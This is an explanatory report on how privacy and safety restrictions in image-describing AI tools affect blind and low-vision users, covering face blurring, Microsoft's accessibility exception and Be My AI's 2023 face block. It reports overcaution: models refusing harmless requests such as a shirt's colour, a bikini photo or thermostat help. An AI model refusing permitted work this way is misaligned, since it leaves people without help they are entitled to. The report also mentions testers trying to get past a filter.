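# Safety restrictions in image-describing AI and their cost to blind and low-vision users

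## How blind people use image-describing AI, and where a restriction can act

Image-describing AI is software that describes a photograph or live camera view in words. Blind and low-vision people (those with no sight, or too little to read or recognise faces reliably) use it for tasks such as reading labels, finding out who is in the room, and checking whether a shirt goes with a pair of trousers. Most current tools rely on a vision-language model, an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text or speech. Users can therefore ask follow-up questions about a picture, whereas older apps gave a single caption.

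Since 2023, developers have withheld some of these models' answers about faces, personal traits such as race and gender, medicines and private documents, to protect privacy and prevent errors and bias. Blind users have objected that a sighted person in the same room can already see much of the withheld information. The strength of that objection depends on the kind of answer and how the developer withholds it.

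### The tools and the tasks

Be My Eyes began in 2015 as an app that connects blind people to sighted volunteers by live video. In March 2026 it announced that it had passed one million blind and low-vision users and ten million volunteers (Be My Eyes, 2026). Its chief executive, Mike Buckley, told Double Tap that it was gaining around 16,000 new users a month (*Be My Eyes Surpasses 1 Million Users*, 2026). Since 2023 the app has also included Be My AI, which answers questions about a photo without a person's help.

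Microsoft's *Seeing AI* is a free app that reads text, describes photos and identifies products, and the company still calls it a research project. Envision, a smaller firm, makes an app, a free assistant called Ally, and glasses designed for blind users. Aira, in California, employs a few hundred trained people who describe what a customer's camera shows, and it has now added AI models developed with Google DeepMind. Its chief executive, Troy Otillio, told Semafor that the human agents would stay because AI still cannot do some tasks, such as working out how many stairs are left in a staircase (*How AI is making assistance for the visually impaired more accessible*, 2026).

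General products now offer similar help. On 1 October 2026 Google launched Guided Vision, a mode of its Gemini Live assistant that describes the camera view and, when the shot misses its target, tells the user to pan right, tilt down or step back. Google developed it with Aira and more than 1,000 of Aira's testers (Keverenge, *Gemini Live's camera just became much more useful for accessibility*, 2026). Meta's camera glasses describe surroundings on request and can call a Be My Eyes volunteer. Google's glasses, which go on sale on 10 December 2026, will include Guided Vision and a link to Aira's human interpreters (ETV Bharat, *Google Launches Gemini-Powered Smartglasses With Strict Privacy Features To Stop Misuse*, 2026). People combine these tools. Michael Cush, who has been legally blind since birth and trains blind New Yorkers in such technology, uses Be My Eyes, Seeing AI and smart glasses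 together to find building numbers and read signs (CBS News, *AI-powered glasses help blind people run races, navigate cities and gain independence*).

Using AI to describe images is now routine, at least among people who answer surveys about technology. In July and August 2026, 60.1% of the 1,780 respondents to WebAIM's *Screen Reader User Survey #11 Results* (2026) said they commonly used AI to generate image descriptions. (A screen reader is software that speaks the contents of a screen.) WebAIM did not control the sample, and more than half of it came from North America. *Innovation for Access* (Hanuschock and Silverman, 2026) reports on a 2025 survey by the American Foundation for the Blind that included 290 blind and low-vision people who used AI descriptions. Of these, 93% used them to read text, 78% to describe photos, 78% to describe scenes and 76% to work out details of an object,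 such as what is in a can.

Faces draw the loudest arguments, but they accounted for few of the uses recorded in one diary study. *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026) draws on 551 diary entries collected from 20 blind and low-vision people in late 2024. Describing other people was the goal in under 1% of uses, and checking one's own appearance in about 2%. But the model declined most requests to describe people, which may have taught users not to ask, and all the participants were experienced with such apps. By contrast, Envision's chief executive, Karthik Mahadevan, said his customers' first question is often "how do I look?", in a BBC article that Antena 3's *„Cum arăt?”* summarised in January 2026.

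### One photograph, five places to withhold something

Suppose a blind woman photographs her kitchen table. A letter from the bank and a bottle of tablets are on it, and a visitor is sitting behind it. Her app sends the photo, with a text instruction she never sees, to a model that usually runs on a company's servers. Be My Eyes, for example, sends photos to a third-party AI provider for processing in the United States. The model writes an answer, and the phone reads it aloud. If she asks a follow-up question, the app typically sends the photo again along with the conversation so far.

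The hidden instruction changes the description a good deal. *GPT-4 Image Recognition* (American Foundation for the Blind, 2024) pointed out that Seeing AI and Be My Eyes gave very different descriptions when both used OpenAI's GPT-4, because each sent the model its own instruction. For their diary study, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues told the model to keep to one sentence and leave out anything obvious to a blind person. Be My AI instead opens with a full description, whatever the user wanted to know. *App's AI 'Eyes' for Blind Users Fall Short* (Robinson, 2026) describes a University of Maryland study in which 11 blind participants, including one who only wanted to find her keys, typically asked questions of 10 to 20 words and got answers more than ten times as long.

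A developer can withhold part of the kitchen-table photo at five points along this path.

| Point | What happens | What she hears | Can she tell? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redaction | Software blurs or masks the visitor's face before the model receives the photo | Clothes and posture, and perhaps a remark about a blur | Only if the answer mentions the blur |
| Refusal | The model receives the whole photo but declines her question about the letter | An apology, sometimes with a reason | Yes, though often not why |
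| Silent omission | The model describes the visitor but leaves out age and race | A fluent, complete-sounding description | No |
| Warning in place of an answer | The model gives general advice and not the dose on the bottle | A suggestion to ask a pharmacist | Yes, but not whether the model could read the label |
| Rule in the app's terms | The company forbids the use, but the software does not block it | Often the full answer | She loses information only if she knows the rule and obeys it |

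Redaction is the hardest of these to get around, because users can't recover the missing pixels by rewording the question. Testers of Be My AI encountered blurred faces in 2023, and Google has built face redaction into its new glasses.

Users can at least tell when the AI refuses a request. In April 2024, a blind user of Meta's glasses complained on AppleVis, a forum for blind users of Apple products, that the assistant would not tell him the colour of his own shirt in a mirror. His post, *big flaw meta ai glasses*, describes a clear case of over-refusal, the refusal of a harmless request. Users can also rephrase a refused request. One of the diary participants got past the filter by accident, with a request that came out as "Discord a man there".

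A blind user cannot easily learn whether a rule or a technical limit stopped the answer. Lachi, a recording artist with a little usable vision, tested Meta's glasses for Consumer Reports. In *Can Meta Glasses Guide the Blind?*, she recalls that the glasses read a street sign but not a licence plate at the same distance, and that she wondered whether Meta had chosen this.

In the diary study, the model refused to read legible text that it classed as sensitive, but gave a confident guess when text was illegible. Someone who took a refusal as a sign of a bad photo, and retook it, would have been misled.

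Users have even less to go on when a description leaves something out without saying so. The glasses told Lachi about people's clothing, hair colour, facial hair and shoe brands, but refused or didn't answer when she asked about race or gender. If she hadn't asked, she wouldn't have known anything was missing. This also makes omissions hard to count, because a diary can't record questions that never occurred to people. Not every omission is a safety measure, since an app that asks for a one-sentence description will lose most of the scene.

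Warnings are more useful alongside an answer than in place of one. One diary participant, who could get no information about emotion, gender or eye colour, wanted best-effort estimates with caveats. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues took up the idea, but in one of their sample answers the model identifies a chocolate cake and then asks the user to check the nutritional label for nuts. A blind user would then need help reading the label, so the advice is of little use unless the model will read it too.

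The fifth kind of restriction is in the terms of service, which few people read. Be My Eyes' *Terms of Service* (2026) forbid users to rely on Be My AI for a prescription dosage or to check food for an allergen. With a few exceptions, users also may not share health information, bank details or passports, and they must have permission from anyone whose face they deliberately submit. But in practice, 91 of the 551 diary entries, which were made in a research app modelled on Seeing AI, contained sensitive material such as medical or financial information or faces. If a user ignores such terms, they don't stop her from getting a description, but they move responsibility for a bad outcome from the company to her.

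### Describing a face, recognising a friend, naming a stranger

Arguments about faces often run together three different functions.

Face description means saying what a face looks like without saying whose it is. The woman who wrote the BBC article, who has been blind all her life, photographs herself after her morning skincare routine and sends the pictures to Be My Eyes. According to Antena 3, the AI once told her that her skin was hydrated but fell short of the poreless, glassy skin in beauty advertisements. It used no name or database to describe her.

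Enrolled-face recognition names people whose faces the user has saved beforehand, ideally with their consent. According to Envision's help pages, the user takes five pictures of a friend from different angles and distances and types in a name. The app then speaks that name whenever its Find People feature recognizes the friend. The friend will usually notice being photographed five times, but the instructions don't include a step for asking permission.

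Stranger identification means naming someone the user has not enrolled. In 2024, two Harvard students added facial recognition to Meta's glasses and could find the names, phone numbers and home addresses of people they looked at (SAN, *Google attempts to distance itself from smart glasses backlash with 'intelligent eyewear'*, 2026).

Enrolled-face recognition and stranger identification can use the same technique. Software computes a faceprint, a list of numbers used to compare images of faces, and looks for a close match. Enrolled-face recognition searches a handful of faces that the user saved, while stranger identification searches a large collection of people who never agreed to be included. A vision-language model may also name a well-known person from its training, without a separate search.

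The distinction matters because a measure against one function can disable another. Blurring a face to prevent a model from naming a stranger also prevents it from describing the stranger's smile. Declining to state someone's gender, however, does little to stop identification. Some proposals fall between the categories. According to SAN, Meta has promised to limit face recognition on its glasses to people the wearer already knows on its platforms. This is narrower than searching the whole web but does not require the wearer to enrol each face.

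### Why the same refusal costs more

If an assistant will not tell a sighted woman the colour of her shirt, she can look for herself, but a blind woman has to find a helper, wait for one, guess or go without the answer.

Having to ask a sighted person instead is a bigger problem for some questions than for others. Lachi often found her airport gate faster by asking staff and fellow travellers than by using the glasses, and she does not count such help as a loss of independence. Asking is harder when the information is private, as with a pregnancy test or the bank letter on the kitchen table. Be My Eyes forbids users to show bank information to its volunteers, so if the model refuses to read the letter, the woman needs a paid interpreter or somebody she trusts. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues say more generally that people may struggle to get sensitive information privately if they have to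 ask a sighted person.

Blind users also run into restrictions more often because they use the tools more. In the survey that Hanuschock and Silverman analysed, 51% of blind and low-vision users relied on AI descriptions at least once a day, compared with 9% of sighted users. Even if a model refused the same share of everyone's requests, blind and low-vision users would be refused more often, and they are less able to look at the images themselves.

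The same survey contains the best argument for caution. Among blind and low-vision users, 21% said that a mistake in an AI description had hurt them, compared with 9% of sighted users. Heavier use may explain part of the gap, but Hanuschock and Silverman also point to higher stakes and the difficulty of checking an answer by eye. One diary participant asked the model whether a piece of cheese had blue mould on it and got the answer no, though a friend standing nearby could see the mould.

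So a restriction on reading medicine labels may protect the blind user it frustrates, if it prevents such errors, but a restriction on naming strangers limits what the blind user can learn in order to protect the strangers.

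## Recognising enrolled faces before 2023, and Microsoft's exception for blind users

Apps for blind people could recognise a friend's face years before they could answer questions about a photograph. In the same period, Facebook and Microsoft both cut back on face analysis, but only Microsoft made an exception for blind users. Facebook stopped naming people in photos in 2021. Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would stop selling estimates of age, gender and emotion, but it kept them in its own app for blind people.

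### How an app puts a name to a face

If the woman with the kitchen table wants her phone to recognise her visitor next time, she first has to enrol him. In Seeing AI, she does this by taking three photographs of him and giving them a name. Software then finds the face in each photograph and converts it into a faceprint. Microsoft calls this a "facial template" in the documentation for Face API, the face-analysis service it sells to other companies, and says that nobody can reconstruct the original photograph from it.

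When she later points the phone at a group, the software finds each face, computes a new faceprint and compares it with every saved one. Each comparison produces a score for how alike the two faces are. In Microsoft's service the score runs from 0 to 1, but a score of 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance that the faces belong to the same person. The developer picks a threshold. If the best score is above the threshold, the app speaks the matching person's name. Otherwise, it treats the person as unknown.

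The app needs a threshold because one saved face will always be the closest match, even for a stranger. Police searches have the same problem, with worse consequences. In *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025), researchers trained a classifier to judge whether the top match in a search was the person in the photo or whether that person was missing from the gallery (the set of saved faces). It worked on blurred and low-resolution pictures as well as on good ones.

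With a stricter matching threshold, the app misnames fewer strangers but fails to recognise more friends. Misnaming a stranger is the worse error for a blind user, because she may open the door to him believing he is her friend. If the app fails to recognise a friend, she is no worse off than she was without it.

The risk of misnaming someone grows with the number of people she has enrolled. Let f be the false-match rate, the chance that one comparison wrongly pairs two different people, and let N be the number of people enrolled. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that a stranger gets somebody's name is 1 − (1 − f)ᴺ. With 30 people enrolled and a false-match rate of 1 in 1,000, that is about 3%, or 15 misnamed strangers in 500 encounters. The table repeats the calculation for more enrolled people and for a lower false-match rate. These figures are illustrative and were not measured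 in a real app.

| People enrolled | Strangers misnamed in 500 encounters, at 1 false match in 1,000 | At 1 false match in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 15 | 0.15 |
| 200 | 91 | 1 |
| 10,000 | Nearly all | 48 |
| 1,000,000 | Nearly all | Nearly all |

In the bottom right-hand cell, each stranger would match ten people on average. NIST, the US standards institute that tests face recognition software, now compares algorithms at a false-match rate of one in a million. Even at that rate, about 63% of strangers would get at least one wrong match in a search of a million faces. An algorithm accurate enough to recognise a blind user's thirty friends can therefore be too inaccurate to identify strangers.

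The independence assumption is a simplification. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* (2022) gives an approximation, f times N when the result is small, but also identifies a commercial algorithm that does not follow it. NIST's fuller formula uses a separate false-match rate for each pairing of demographic groups, so the result depends on the demographics of both the people in the gallery and the people who walk past. According to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance*, NIST found in 2019 that many of the less accurate algorithms produced more false positives for West African, East African and East Asian people than for Eastern Europeans, while the most accurate ones showed no detectable difference. An app using a less accurate algorithm could therefore misname strangers more often in Lagos than in Warsaw, even with the same number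 of saved friends.

### Seeing AI's Person channel

Microsoft released Seeing AI for the iPhone in July 2017, in six countries. In *Seeing AI App is Now Available in the iOS app store*, Microsoft promised that the app would recognise people by their faces and describe their gender, expression and other characteristics. A single feature called Person both recognised enrolled faces and described faces. Eadicicco (2017) pointed out in *Microsoft's New iPhone App Helps Blind People 'See' What's Around Them* that the descriptions drew on AI technology Microsoft had already used for fun, to guess people's ages from selfies. By March 2019 the app was recognising faces on the phone itself, according to *What's new with Seeing AI* by Shaikh, who led the project.

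James Fala demonstrates the feature in a tutorial for Lighthouse Guild, an American organisation for people with vision loss. When he points the phone at Fio, a person he has saved, the app says Fio's name. When he points it at Ela, a co-worker he has not saved, the app reports only that there is one face and how far away it is. If he then takes a picture, the app still does not name Ela, but it estimates her age as 21 and says that she has brown hair and a neutral expression. It describes a man as a "32-year-old man with brown hair and a beard, looking neutral."

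Fala advises users to enrol people in good light and from close up. This is awkward for someone who cannot see the screen, and it usually requires the other person's cooperation.

### A week with Facebook's prototype

Enrolling friends one at a time also leaves out everyone the user has not yet photographed. Facebook already had labelled photos of its users' friends, and a team from Facebook and Cornell Tech used those instead in Accessibility Bot, a research prototype inside Facebook Messenger. *A Face Recognition Application for People with Visual Impairments* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2018) describes the prototype.

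They started by interviewing eight legally blind people. All eight thought they had a right to know who was around them, since sighted people always know. The interviewees cared most about who people were, then where they were, then what they looked like, and least about their facial expressions. One wanted to spot well-known people at events, for networking.

The prototype told the user how many faces were in view. A double tap then sent the current frame to a server, which could name only the user's Facebook friends who had turned on tag suggestions. That setting let Facebook recognise people in photos their friends uploaded. The server labelled everyone else "unknown person". To improve accuracy, the researchers also limited the search to the user's 200 closest friends, judged by their Facebook ties.

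Six legally blind people used the prototype in their daily lives for a week, at home, at parties, at work and in one case while camping. The algorithm had scored above 97% on a standard test set of more than 60,000 pictures of people from public Flickr albums. Participants estimated its accuracy at 63% on average, with individual estimates from 20% to 90%. They often asked a sighted person to check the results, but the researchers could not calculate the true figure because they had chosen not to collect photos showing people outside the study.

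Zhao and colleagues attributed most of the gap to the participants' photographs, which were often dark or blurred, or cut off part of a face. Two people with a little remaining vision rated the prototype very helpful, because they could use that vision to aim the camera. The two who were totally blind generally found it no help at all, although one thought slightly better of it by the end of the week.

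A privacy safeguard made the phone harder to aim and the answers worse, although it did not forbid any answer. The researchers required the double tap so that the software would recognise faces only when the user clearly intended it. They hoped this would ease bystanders' fear of being recorded without knowing it. But the tap took time and shook the phone, and it gave the software a single still frame when several in a row would have produced better results. All six participants would have preferred continuous recognition.

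The participants disagreed about consent. One, whom the paper calls Peter, liked that the prototype ignored people who were not his Facebook friends and thought this would probably settle the privacy question. He also argued that since a sighted person could see who he was, he should be able to identify them too. Anne found the limit frustrating. She wanted the prototype to recognise other people she met regularly, including those who preferred not to have photos on Facebook. Those people might well have refused consent. Matt thought that scanning a room with a phone would make others uncomfortable and make blind people "look like a creep".

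Participants said their friends and family were supportive, but the study did not interview them or any of the strangers the system labelled as unknown. Zhao and colleagues concluded that the public debate about real-time face recognition neglects access and equity. Three of the four authors gave Facebook as an affiliation, so the company had an interest in this argument, but the participants' complaints support it.

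### Facebook switches off the names

By then Facebook was also naming people in automatic alt text, the photo descriptions its software writes for screen readers to read aloud. These descriptions could include the names of friends who had opted in to face recognition.

This ended when Facebook announced on 2 November 2021 that it would shut down its face recognition system and delete the faceprints of more than a billion people. Ortutay (2021) reported for the Associated Press that the decision came amid concern about misuse of the technology by governments and police. In *An Update On Our Use of Face Recognition*, Pesenti (2021), vice president of artificial intelligence at Facebook's newly named parent company, Meta, wrote that more than a third of Facebook's daily users had opted in to face recognition and that regulators had yet to provide clear rules.

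Pesenti acknowledged what blind users would lose. Alt text would still count the people in a photo but would no longer name them. Until then it had identified people in about 4% of photos. That figure covers all photos, including landscapes and plates of food, so it is a poor measure of how often a blind user heard a name when a friend was in the picture. Pesenti said it was valuable to be able to tell a blind person that a photo showed a school friend or former colleague. Facebook would continue to encourage people to tag their friends by hand, which helps a blind reader only when someone does it.

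Pesenti said Meta was removing the feature anyway because it depended on checking the faces in a photo against a database of everyone who had opted in. Meta was moving away from such broad identification towards narrower uses, such as helping people regain access to a locked account or verifying their identity for financial products.

Even to keep the names only for screen-reader users, a small group, Meta would have had to store a faceprint of anyone who might appear in their photos. That would have preserved much of the database that critics wanted deleted. Pesenti saw more promise in matching faces on a person's own device, without sending face data to a server. Meta later returned to face recognition with a plan for its smart glasses.

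### Microsoft's exception

Microsoft's technical problem was different because estimating someone's age from a photo does not require a database of faces, or even a faceprint. The company could therefore withdraw the estimates from most customers and keep them for a few without storing anything about the people in the pictures.

Microsoft announced the change on 21 June 2022, together with a new version of its internal rules, the Responsible AI Standard. According to its *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition*, Face API would no longer infer emotional states, gender, age, smile, facial hair, hair or makeup. New customers could not use these functions from that day, and existing customers had until 30 June 2023 to stop using them.

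Under a separate rule on recognition, new customers had to apply before they could use Face API to identify people, and existing customers would lose access on 30 June 2023 unless Microsoft had approved their use of it. Microsoft confirmed in a service notice the following month that the rule also covered celebrity recognition. Customers could still detect faces and check whether people were wearing glasses without approval.

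The exception for blind users is in two sentences about halfway through the announcement. Microsoft wrote that the retired functions could be valuable in "controlled accessibility scenarios", and that it would continue to build them into applications such as Seeing AI. It did not explain what made a scenario controlled. Natasha Crampton, the company's chief responsible AI officer, explained the withdrawal in a companion post but did not mention the exception. Fortune (2022) reported the exception the same day.

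Microsoft's exception for blind users was an early example of an accessibility permission, a looser rule that a developer sets for a use because it serves disabled people. Whether the exception made sense depends on which of Microsoft's reasons for the withdrawal one considers.

One reason was Microsoft's fear that customers could use the estimates to stereotype people, discriminate against them or unfairly deny them services. A shop or an employer could do this to thousands of people through an automated system. The exception is easy to defend on this point, because a blind person who hears that the man opposite looks about 32 learns roughly what a sighted person would have noticed, and could not do the same damage.

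The other reason was that emotion recognition may not work. In Crampton's post, Microsoft (2022) cited the lack of scientific consensus on what "emotions" are and the difficulty of applying such inferences across regions and demographic groups. If anything, these problems matter more when the listener is blind, because she can't check the result against the face. Anne had noticed this problem in the Facebook study, when the prototype reported a "sad" expression on someone who, as far as she could tell, just wasn't smiling.

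Even so, most of the participants in that study valued the information. Peter used it to decide whether to approach somebody, and he preferred an imperfect description to none. Microsoft's specific doubts concerned emotion, and it could have met the scientific objection by having the app report only what is visible, such as a smile or a frown, and leave the interpretation to the user. Instead, it retired "smile" along with "emotional states". It also retired hair, facial hair and makeup, which are ordinary details of appearance. Four of the six people in the Facebook study had used the prototype as a mirror, and Peter took "no facial hair" as confirmation that he had shaved properly. The withdrawal would have ended such answers in any app that got them from Face API, unless the developer found another supplier.

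The exception did little to help those other developers. Microsoft still says in its documentation that it restricts the retired functions to select accessibility scenarios "such as those provided by Seeing AI". That wording leaves room for other accessibility apps, but it names only Microsoft's own. The company's list of approved uses for face identification includes controlling entry to buildings, searching media archives and finding missing persons, but not helping a blind person recognise friends.

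Seeing AI itself has kept both functions. According to Microsoft's App Store listing, for a version updated in March 2026, users can save photos of friends and co-workers and get estimates of age, gender and expression. The listing may be out of date, since it still advertises World, an indoor navigation feature that an AppleVis user reported missing in September 2025. But the same user found all the other older features in place after a redesign, most of them under a tab labelled "Miscellaneous". The app has run on Android as well as Apple devices since December 2023, when Microsoft's *Seeing AI App Launches on Android* also announced richer, AI-generated descriptions of photos.

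### Who gets asked

The case for enrolled-face recognition rests largely on consent, but the apps handled consent differently. Facebook users chose whether to have their own faces recognised, and could later reverse that choice and have their faceprints deleted. In Seeing AI, as in Envision's app, the user creates the entry for someone else's face, and the steps in Fala's tutorial do not include asking the friend's permission. The user also decides how long the entry stays on her phone.

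The consent Facebook obtained was formally stronger but vaguer about purpose. People who turned on tag suggestions had agreed that Facebook could recognise them in photos their friends uploaded. Accessibility Bot relied on that setting to recognise them live through a phone camera at a party. Some would surely have agreed to this too, particularly to help a blind friend, but nobody had asked them. A person who poses for Seeing AI at least has a fair idea of who will use the pictures and for what.

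Neither arrangement covers the people the app does not name. To determine that a passer-by is not one of her thirty friends, the software must compute his faceprint and compare it with theirs, although he has not consented to being scanned. Pesenti acknowledged that Facebook's system worked the same way when he described software that evaluated the faces in a photo to look for people who had opted in.

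How much this matters depends mainly on what happens to the faceprint. If the phone makes the comparison and discards the result, the passer-by loses very little privacy, arguably less than when a sighted stranger looks at him and remembers his face. Accessibility Bot sent the picture to a server, which deleted it after the search, so bystanders had to trust Facebook to do this. Some critics object even to systems that store their data on the phone. Scientific American described one such app, designed for people with face blindness, who cannot recognise people they have met. Jason Schultz, a law professor at New York University, remained wary because of the harm to everyone the user would be surveilling. The app also let users enrol a person from an existing photograph, which removes the safeguard of having to ask the person to stand still.

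Asking every passer-by is hardly possible. Microsoft tells businesses that use Face API to inform people on their premises conspicuously that face recognition is in use, but concedes in its documentation that effective disclosure in public spaces is "extremely difficult". An office can put up a sign, but a blind woman on a train would have to tell the other passengers what her phone is doing. That would also reveal her disability, which is close to what Matt feared. The passengers would still have to take her word that the phone was comparing their faces with those of thirty friends and not searching the whole internet.

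## The Be My AI test of 2023, and the blurring of faces

Be My Eyes began testing OpenAI's GPT-4 with blind users in March 2023. The model described a face the same way it described a sofa or a street sign. It did not compare faceprints, and testers did not enrol their friends' faces. OpenAI was still hiding faces from the model by July, and for about a week in September the app rejected many photos just because they showed a person.

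### The test and its early results

Be My Eyes announced the test of its tool, then called Virtual Volunteer, on 14 March 2023 in *Introducing Be My AI (formerly Virtual Volunteer) for People who are Blind* (2023). OpenAI's *Be My Eyes* described GPT-4's image input as still a research preview. Three days later, in TNW's *New GPT-4 app can be 'life-changing' for visually-impaired people, say users* (2023), Mike Buckley of Be My Eyes promised a cautious release. He said earlier image-description software had not convinced the company because it made too many mistakes and could not hold a conversation.

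On 6 July 2023, Buckley told the National Federation of the Blind, an American organisation of blind people, that nearly 200 blind and low-vision testers had held more than 7,000 sessions with the tool. They had used it on subway maps, in airports, and on menus to find the vegetarian dish. One tester had told the company, "I'd feel an incredible loss if I no longer had access". The testers disliked the tool's name, so Buckley announced a new one, Be My AI. The federation later printed the speech as *Artificial Intelligence Directed by the Blind* (2024).

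The test then grew quickly. On 25 August, Andy Lane put the number of testers at over 3,500 in the comments on AppleVis' *Introducing Be My Eyes' Virtual Volunteer* (2023), a podcast page where testers discussed the tool for months. Lane had been testing it for more than five months and often passed on news from the company. Be My Eyes later counted 19,000 blind testers.

Be My Eyes had built the tool partly for people who were reluctant to call a volunteer. According to Buckley, some did not want a stranger to see a messy kitchen, and others worried about taking up time that someone else needed more. Calling a volunteer was a poor substitute for these users when the AI would not answer.

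### Faces disappear by July

Jonathan Mosen, a blind chief executive of an employment agency in New Zealand, was one of the early testers. In a New York Times report of July 2023, which the Deccan Herald also ran, he recalled photographing the dispensers in a hotel bathroom and learning which held shampoo, conditioner and shower gel. He had also found a picture on social media captioned as a happy woman with blond hair. The model's description included her dark blue shirt and the fact that she was taking a selfie in a full-length mirror, and he could ask about her shoes.

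Then the app stopped describing people's faces and said they had been obscured for privacy reasons. Mosen was disappointed and felt he should have the same information as a sighted person.

The change came before Buckley's speech on 6 July, but its exact date is uncertain. On stage, he photographed the federation's president, Mark Riccobono, and the app described him as a man in a suit and tie standing near a podium. Buckley told the audience that the system had blurred Riccobono's face. He asked how blind people were supposed to use such a tool on social media, or to look at holiday cards with pictures of their grandchildren, and said they would probably have to lobby regulators.

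Sandhini Agarwal, a policy researcher at OpenAI, gave the New York Times several reasons for the company's caution. The model could name some people, mainly public figures, and recognised OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, but not other employees. It might make up a name for someone who was only slightly famous. OpenAI also worried about what the model would say about a stranger's gender or emotional state. The newspaper also pointed out a legal risk, since Illinois and Europe require companies to get people's consent before using biometric information such as a faceprint.

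Blurring every face is a blunt response to the first of these worries. If the model could name public figures but not ordinary people, Buckley's listeners lost descriptions of their grandchildren's smiles to prevent the model from naming celebrities. The worry about mistakes over gender and emotion justifies the blur better, because the model could make those mistakes about anyone.

Other companies were at least as cautious. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which used the same OpenAI technology, told some users that "privacy blur hides faces from Bing chat". Bing could not describe the blurred face to its users, but it suggested how to find out who the person was through Google Images or social media. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI doesn't want GPT-4 to be used for facial recognition*, Google's Bard deleted any uploaded picture of a person.

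### On, off and on again in September

Most of what is known about the following weeks comes from dated posts on AppleVis, which Be My Eyes now owns.

| Date in 2023 | What testers reported |
|---|---|
| From March | Descriptions that included faces |
| By 6 July | Faces blurred, but clothes and surroundings still described |
| 8 September | Faces described again |
| 11 September | A notice about "sensitive content" in place of photos of people |
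| 14 September | A new notice that mentioned faces or people |
| 17 September | Some photos of people described, others still blocked |
| 19 September | Faces described again |

Lane explained that, during the summer, software had blurred the faces in each photo before the AI received it. On 6 September another tester, Panais, thought he had found a way round this by choosing a saved picture instead of taking one in the app, but he soon reported that the face was still blurred. Two days later, faces were suddenly visible again.

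The block that followed was more drastic than the blur. A tester called Michael had heard what he considered a beautiful description of his nephew smiling with a dog in his arms. When he submitted the same photo again on 11 September, the model described only a placeholder, with text saying that the image was blocked because it might contain sensitive content. Software had evidently replaced the whole photo with this notice, so Michael could not even ask about the dog.

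The filter was inconsistent. Michael got the same message for a birthday card from his grandmother, but when Martin, another tester, photographed the framed pictures on his wall, he heard a detailed description of Michael Jackson. Similar pictures from Martin's photo library failed. On 17 September, Quinton Williams reported on AppleVis that a friend in Canada had received a full description of three people taking a selfie at night. Some testers wondered whether the block depended on location. Michael turned off location services and Wi-Fi and tried a VPN, which makes a device appear to be somewhere else, but his photos stayed blocked. The filter may have just missed some faces.

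David Redmond's account for Vision Ireland, the Irish sight loss agency, does not mention the days when the app described faces. He wrote that it went straight from blurring faces to blocking every image that contained one. But Peggy Kern, in a voice message to Mosen's podcast, Living Blindfully, gave the same order as the forum: blurred faces, then a few days of full descriptions, then nothing at all. Two independent accounts agree, so the interval almost certainly happened, at least for some testers.

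It is less clear whether anyone intended it. Lane guessed on AppleVis that OpenAI had enabled face descriptions by mistake and was now rejecting every photo with a face as a temporary fix. Another tester, LaBoheme, denied that the policy had changed, arguing that the app had never fully described faces and that anyone who doubted this should ask it about a person's eyebrows, ears or chin. Martin replied that the model had answered such questions for him just over a week earlier. LaBoheme may have been right that the descriptions were always patchy, but that does not explain why the app described a photo one day and returned only a notice for it the next.

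Redmond and the forum agree that the block on faces ended on the morning of 19 September. Redmond and his colleagues were about to go live with a podcast about the block. Vision Ireland's *Talking Technology Podcast Episode 40* still lists it as that week's news.

### What testers lost

While faces were only blurred, testers could still learn a lot about photos of people. Kern said she had valued knowing what people were wearing or doing. The September block removed those details too. She could no longer find out about the setting of photos with people in them, which were most of her photos. When she took a selfie to hear how the app would describe her outfit, she got no description.

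Tree and a boyfriend in Britain, both blind, had been sending each other pictures, such as his new haircut or Tree at the beach, as sighted couples do. Tree had opposed Be My AI before trying it, but then found that it enhanced the relationship. Tree compared the block to having both eyes gouged out. Michael and his wife had been going through old photos of their marriage and honeymoon. Redmond had seen people say, with emotion, that the tool had described their children to them for the first time.

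A description can help a blind person identify people in a photo even if it doesn't name them. Mr grieves, a tester who had lost his sight fairly recently, got married in September. The day before the wedding, he had Be My AI describe a photo of a family gathering, and he could work out who everyone was because he remembered what his relatives looked like. When he tried the wedding photos, the app blocked them, and he felt excluded again. His sighted wife could have described them, but he said that was "not the same thing". After the app resumed describing faces, he finally found out why somebody had captioned one of the pictures "Wow!"

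Martin wanted to do without a sighted helper for a more private reason. He was using Facebook's dating service and wanted to know what the people who liked his profile looked like. He thought he should be able to handle something so personal alone.

Users also complained about refusals that did not concern faces. On 7 September, before the block began, the model refused on privacy grounds to say more about a photo of Michael's wife in a bikini. His wife, who was listening, laughed and asked why she would have posed in a bikini on a beach if she had wanted privacy. Paul Martz, in a cold hotel room, asked how to turn up the thermostat, and the model cited a safety constraint. A volunteer then found two raised buttons shaped like arrows. Both are plain cases of over-refusal. Unlike the face filter's restrictions, these refusals came from the model's answers to questions about images it had received.

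### How many people the block affected

These accounts establish that the block happened and roughly when, because people in several countries described the same notice in dated posts. The accounts also show what kinds of use the block interrupted, which the companies might not have guessed from a count of failed requests.

These accounts are weak evidence of how common the problem was. At least ten of the thousands of testers reported blocked photos on the AppleVis thread, but most testers never posted there. People are more likely to post when something goes wrong, and a few regulars wrote a large share of the comments. All of them had volunteered for an early test, so they were probably keener on the technology than most blind people. Some testers hardly noticed the blocking. In the middle of the week when photos were being blocked, Missy Hoppe wrote on AppleVis that the app had amazed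 her by telling apart the stuffed animals in her collection.

Users rarely asked for descriptions of people in the later diary study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, but that does not settle the question either, because the September filter reacted to people in the picture, whatever the user wanted to know. Someone photographing a restaurant to find an empty table could set it off if other diners were in the picture. Only the companies' logs could show how many photos the filter stopped and how many testers gave up.

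### Blame

Redmond reported that arguments in Facebook groups became very heated, with some people blaming Be My Eyes. He thought the anger became irrational after a certain point, though he did not call it unjustified.

On AppleVis, more of the criticism went to OpenAI, partly because Lane kept explaining that Be My Eyes had little control. This did not satisfy Amir Soleimani, who asked what the two teams had been doing for months if they had not foreseen what blind people would need, and why Be My Eyes had not asked for a different kind of access to the model. Kevin, a listener in Malaysia, told Mosen's podcast that the restriction was paternalistic and that blind organisations should put pressure on OpenAI.

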